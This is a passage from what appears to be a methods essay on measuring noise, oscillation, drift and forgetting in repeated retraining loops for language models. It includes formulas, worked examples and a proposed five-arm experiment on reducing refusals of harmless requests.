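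Averaging ten scorings on the same prompts would reduce the prediction noise to 0.25 points but leave the data noise at 0.75. *AutoSFT* (He, Sun et al., 2026) averaged ten scorings per checkpoint in retraining loops of 30 and 50 rounds. The averaging made the rounds easier to compare but could not show how much the scores would change on new prompts.

Data noise matters less when comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts, because much of it affects both equally. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs differed by 1.7 standard errors on a coding test, and by 3.5 after averaging each question's results over five neighbouring checkpoints.

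### Why an unchanged model appears to see-saw

If nobody trains the model, its scores are a constant plus noise. The change from round 1 to round 2 is n(2) − n(1), where n is the noise, and the next change is n(3) − n(2). The noise in round 2 raises one change and lowers the other by the same amount. The two changes therefore have a covariance of −σ². Each has a variance of 2σ², so their correlation is

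−σ²/(2σ²) = −0.5.

Even when a model hasn't changed, noise makes its scores reverse direction about two times in three, so a chart of rises followed by falls is not evidence of oscillation.

The same effect can mislead a developer who estimates the gain by comparing each score with the change that follows it. Even without any training, a score that is 2 points too high is followed, on average, by a fall of 2 points, so the estimated gain is 1.

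*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a noisy score for progress. A model scored 0.52 on 50 samples, and the agent spent the next six rounds trying to reproduce or beat that result. Scores from similar strategies differed by about 0.06, less than the standard error of 0.07 for a 50-sample test.

Once training responds to the noise, the scores themselves become negatively correlated. With a gain of 1 and a model that starts on target, each correction removes the latest noise from the model's true rate, so the next score is n(t+1) − n(t). Neighbouring scores then have a correlation of −0.5. At other gains it is −g/2, while neighbouring true rates have a correlation of 1 − g:

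| Gain | Correlation of neighbouring scores | Correlation of neighbouring true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

At a gain of 1, the true rate moves at random from round to round without alternating, even though the scores appear to alternate. Training randomness changes the middle column but not the last one.

### Tests for oscillation and drift

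To test for oscillation, a developer can score every saved checkpoint on held-out prompts and calculate the correlation between scores from neighbouring rounds. The noise in these scores never influenced training, so it can weaken the correlation but not create a negative one. A clearly negative value means the model itself is alternating from round to round.

A single run of ten rounds has only nine pairs of neighbouring rounds, so the standard error is about 0.33, too large to distinguish 0 from −0.5 reliably. The developer needs several runs, and should subtract each round's average across runs from the individual results for that round. Otherwise the initial move from 12% towards 5%, which every run shares, would dominate the result.

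Late scores and safety multipliers can cause slower swings, which this test would miss. In a regular six-round cycle, the correlation is +0.5 between neighbouring rounds and −1 between rounds three apart, so the developer should also check longer intervals.

Fitting a line through the scores from all the rounds measures drift more precisely than comparing only the first and last scores. Over ten rounds of training with 1.09 points of noise per score, the standard error of the total change is about 1.0 points when fitting a line and 1.5 when comparing only two scores.

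A line fitted to one run can't distinguish a steady push from a random walk, but comparing several runs can. Under a steady push, the runs move in the same direction, while in a random walk they spread apart and their average stays near its starting value. A fixed threshold, such as the 15-point rise that Roe and colleagues required to count a change as amplification, would miss slow drift.

### Other measures

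| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated scoring of one checkpoint | Prediction noise | Unrepresentative prompts |
| Correlation between rounds on held-out prompts | Alternation | Slow cycles, unless the developer checks longer intervals |
| Gap between loop and held-out scores | Overfitting to the evaluation | Faults that both tests share |
| Answers that turn from right to wrong | Losses hidden by gains elsewhere | Behaviour outside the test |
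| KL divergence from the original model | Total movement | Whether the movement does harm |
| Distance between reward distributions | Reward models that spread their scores differently | Disagreement about individual answers |

An average can stay level while a model loses some abilities and gains others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* therefore counts the questions a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and separately counts the reverse. It also subtracts an allowance for lucky guesses:

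(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after),

where k is the number of options per question. With four options and an accuracy of 80% both times, the allowance is 1.3 percentage points. But if the model knows the same 73% of answers both times and guesses the rest, chance alone turns 5% of all answers from right to wrong. A safer baseline is the number of changes between two scorings of the original model. In the example with 40 uncertain prompts, two scorings of the same checkpoint would typically show ten prompts changing from refused to answered, and ten changing back.

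KL divergence summarises how far the whole output distribution has moved. For small movements, it grows roughly with the square of the distance. On a fixed set of prompts, it therefore grows with the square of the number of rounds if each round moves the model in the same direction, and in proportion to the number of rounds if the model follows a random walk. If the divergence keeps rising after the refusal rate has settled, something else in the model is still changing.

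The divergence is a poor measure of damage. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that it reliably predicted how much models forgot, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), models trained on one biomedical dataset often forgot less when the divergence was larger, though each comparison covered only six models.

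To compare reward models, Wolf and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measured the distance between the score distributions using maximum mean discrepancy. The square of this distance is the average similarity between scores within the first set, plus the same average within the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two. Scores that lie close together count as similar. The distance is zero for identical distributions, and differences among the highest scores increase it even if the averages match.

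Two reward models could still have identical score distributions but rank the answers in opposite order. A developer should therefore also check how often they agree on which of two answers is better.

### Estimating feedback from three models

Hardt's method of estimating a model's influence on its own data from three successive models can combine several behaviours. If retraining has no penalty, the estimate is

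b = sum of (second change × first change) / sum of (first change)²,

where each sum covers all the predictions or behaviours measured.

For example, suppose a chatbot's average answer lengths change as follows:

| Model | Factual answers, words | Advice, words |
|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 200 |
| Second | 300 | 240 |
| Third | 250 | 260 |

The first changes are −100 and +40, and the second are −50 and +20, so

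b = (5,000 + 800)/(10,000 + 1,600) = 0.5.

The formula (second − b × first)/(1 − b) gives stable lengths of 200 words for factual answers and 280 for advice. The developer could train directly towards those lengths instead of waiting for the loop to approach them.

The calculation assumes exact measurements. For factual answers alone, measuring 310 words instead of 300 for the second model would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67. Two models later, when the true lengths are 250, 225 and 212.5, measuring 235 instead of 225 would give an estimate of 1.5 and wrongly suggest that the loop is unstable. If the model isn't changing at all, successive changes caused by noise have a correlation of −0.5, and the estimate tends towards that value.

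The estimate also fails if conditions change between rounds. In the example, users want factual answers of 100 + 0.5h words when the current answers average h words. If an outside event raises the 100 to 130 before the third model is trained, that model's answers will average 280 words instead of 250. The estimate then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although users react as strongly as before, and the predicted stable length is 275 words instead of the correct 260.

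If the 100 stayed the same but the users' reaction strengthened from 0.5 to 0.6, the third model would also average 280 words, and the estimate would fall while the influence rose. If nothing changed after that, a fourth model would average 270 words in the first case and 268 in the second, a difference that noise could easily hide.

A round of ordinary fine-tuning rarely corrects the whole error, which makes the ratio of successive changes harder to interpret. With gain g and influence β, this ratio is 1 − g(1 − β). A ratio of 0.5 could mean full corrections under an influence of 0.5 (g = 1, β = 0.5) or half corrections towards a fixed target (g = 0.5, β = 0). To distinguish these cases, the developer has to measure the effect of training on a fixed set of prompts and preferences.

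### An experiment with five arms

No experiment described so far compares latest-only training with its alternatives over many rounds while also controlling for noise. The refusal example could provide one. All runs would start from a model that refuses 12% of harmless requests, with a target of 5%. Each run in the first four arms would go through ten rounds, continuing from its own last checkpoint:

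1. In the latest-only arm, each correction aims to remove half of the latest measured error.
2. In the averaged arm, it aims to remove half of a running average in which the newest score has a weight of 0.5.
3. In the regularised arm, training uses the latest score but adds a KL penalty that pulls the model about a fifth of the way back towards the original each round.
4. In the shuffled arm, each run receives the score of a randomly chosen latest-only run from the same round.
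5. In the untrained arm, researchers score the original model again every round without changing it.

The shuffled arm receives the same average amount of training as the latest-only arm, but its corrections do not depend on its own errors, so any difference between the two must come from the feedback. The comparison is worth making because random recipes did about as well as guided ones in *MM-DataLoop*.

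A control arm without retraining would show how much scores change by chance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included an unchanged control in *Trace Evolution Bench*, a study of agents that revise their own instructions or notes without changing any weights. They scored an unchanged agent four times on the same 40 coding tasks. With DeepSeek v4 Pro, its success rate varied by 7.5, 5 and 12.5 points in three series.

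An update counted as an improvement only if its gain exceeded the unchanged agent's gain by more than the range of the unchanged agent's scores. Seven of nine updates to the DeepSeek agent passed this test, but the pattern did not hold for two other models. In one series, the unchanged agent's score fell by 7.5 points, the full width of its range, so any update with a gain above zero passed. A single series of scores from an unchanged agent is therefore a weak control, and the proposed experiment would need many.

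Researchers should grade all the held-out answers together at the end, using the same server and grader, with the checkpoints mixed in random order. They should report the final model's results instead of the best round's, because picking the highest score favours lucky results.

### Sample sizes

At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors. For two checkpoints tested on separate samples of 400 prompts, that is a difference of about 4.3 points, or 1.4 points with 4,000 prompts each. The 35-question refusal test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* could detect only differences of at least 11 to 23 points.

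The loop should therefore use 400 fresh prompts per round, as a developer might, and researchers should score every checkpoint on 4,000 held-out prompts. The over-refusal benchmarks in the earlier example are far smaller, so researchers would have to write and check many more prompts.

Twenty runs per arm, each with a different seed, would be enough for the main comparisons. If τ is half a point, the experiment could detect a difference of about 0.8 points between the average refusal rates of two arms. The standard error of the correlation between neighbouring rounds would be about 0.075. Both figures depend on τ and on the effect of a given number of training examples, so a pilot study should measure these first.

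The four trained arms would need 800 rounds of training. He and colleagues report that a single agent trained and evaluated a model with 1.7 billion weights 32 times within 11.5 hours. At that pace, 800 rounds would take about 290 hours, plus the time for the larger held-out tests.

Researchers should also choose the main comparisons in advance, since testing many behaviours in every round will produce some differences by chance. *evalci* (2026) reports that in one public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

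### What each hypothesis predicts

If the linear equation is roughly right, the latest-only runs will settle around 5%, with a typical spread of 0.85 points. The shuffled runs will also average about 5%, but their errors will accumulate, so after ten rounds a run will typically be 2.7 points from that average. If both sets of runs spread equally, the scores are not helping to correct the model.

The averaged runs should dip to about 3.7% after four rounds before returning towards 5%. Their final spread would be 0.88 points, so averaging would not make the model steadier here. Averaging filters out some test noise but reacts more slowly to random changes from training. The regularised runs should settle near 7.3%, because the penalty keeps pulling them towards the original 12%.

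| Hypothesis | Result in the latest-only arm | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop settles | Average of 5% and a correlation of about 0.5 between neighbouring true rates | Shuffled runs spread much further |
| The loop oscillates | Negative correlation between neighbouring true rates | Averaged runs alternate less or not at all |
| Other behaviours drift | Refusals stay near 5% while another behaviour moves in most runs | Regularised runs move less |
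| The model overfits to the evaluation | Loop score near 5% but a higher held-out rate | The gap shrinks when each round uses fresh prompts |

The planned gain of 0.5 should not cause oscillation. If the runs oscillated anyway, that would mean the model responded far more strongly than the pilot suggested. A second set of latest-only and averaged runs, with corrections three times as large, would raise the gain to 1.5 and test the prediction directly. The true rates in consecutive rounds should then have a correlation of −0.5 in the latest-only runs and a positive correlation in the averaged runs.

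To measure drift, researchers could test sycophancy on 1,000 other prompts. If sycophancy changes by a random one point each round, they could detect an average drift of about 2 points over ten rounds with 20 runs. A steady push of half a point per round would produce a drift of 5 points. If the shuffled runs drifted as far as the latest-only runs, the drift would come from the training itself rather than the feedback.

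Testing for overfitting requires another set of latest-only runs, each reusing its own list of prompts every round. Peculiarities of the lists would make the held-out rate too high in some runs and too low in others, so their effects would largely average out. Overfitting would leave the held-out rate above the loop score in most runs.
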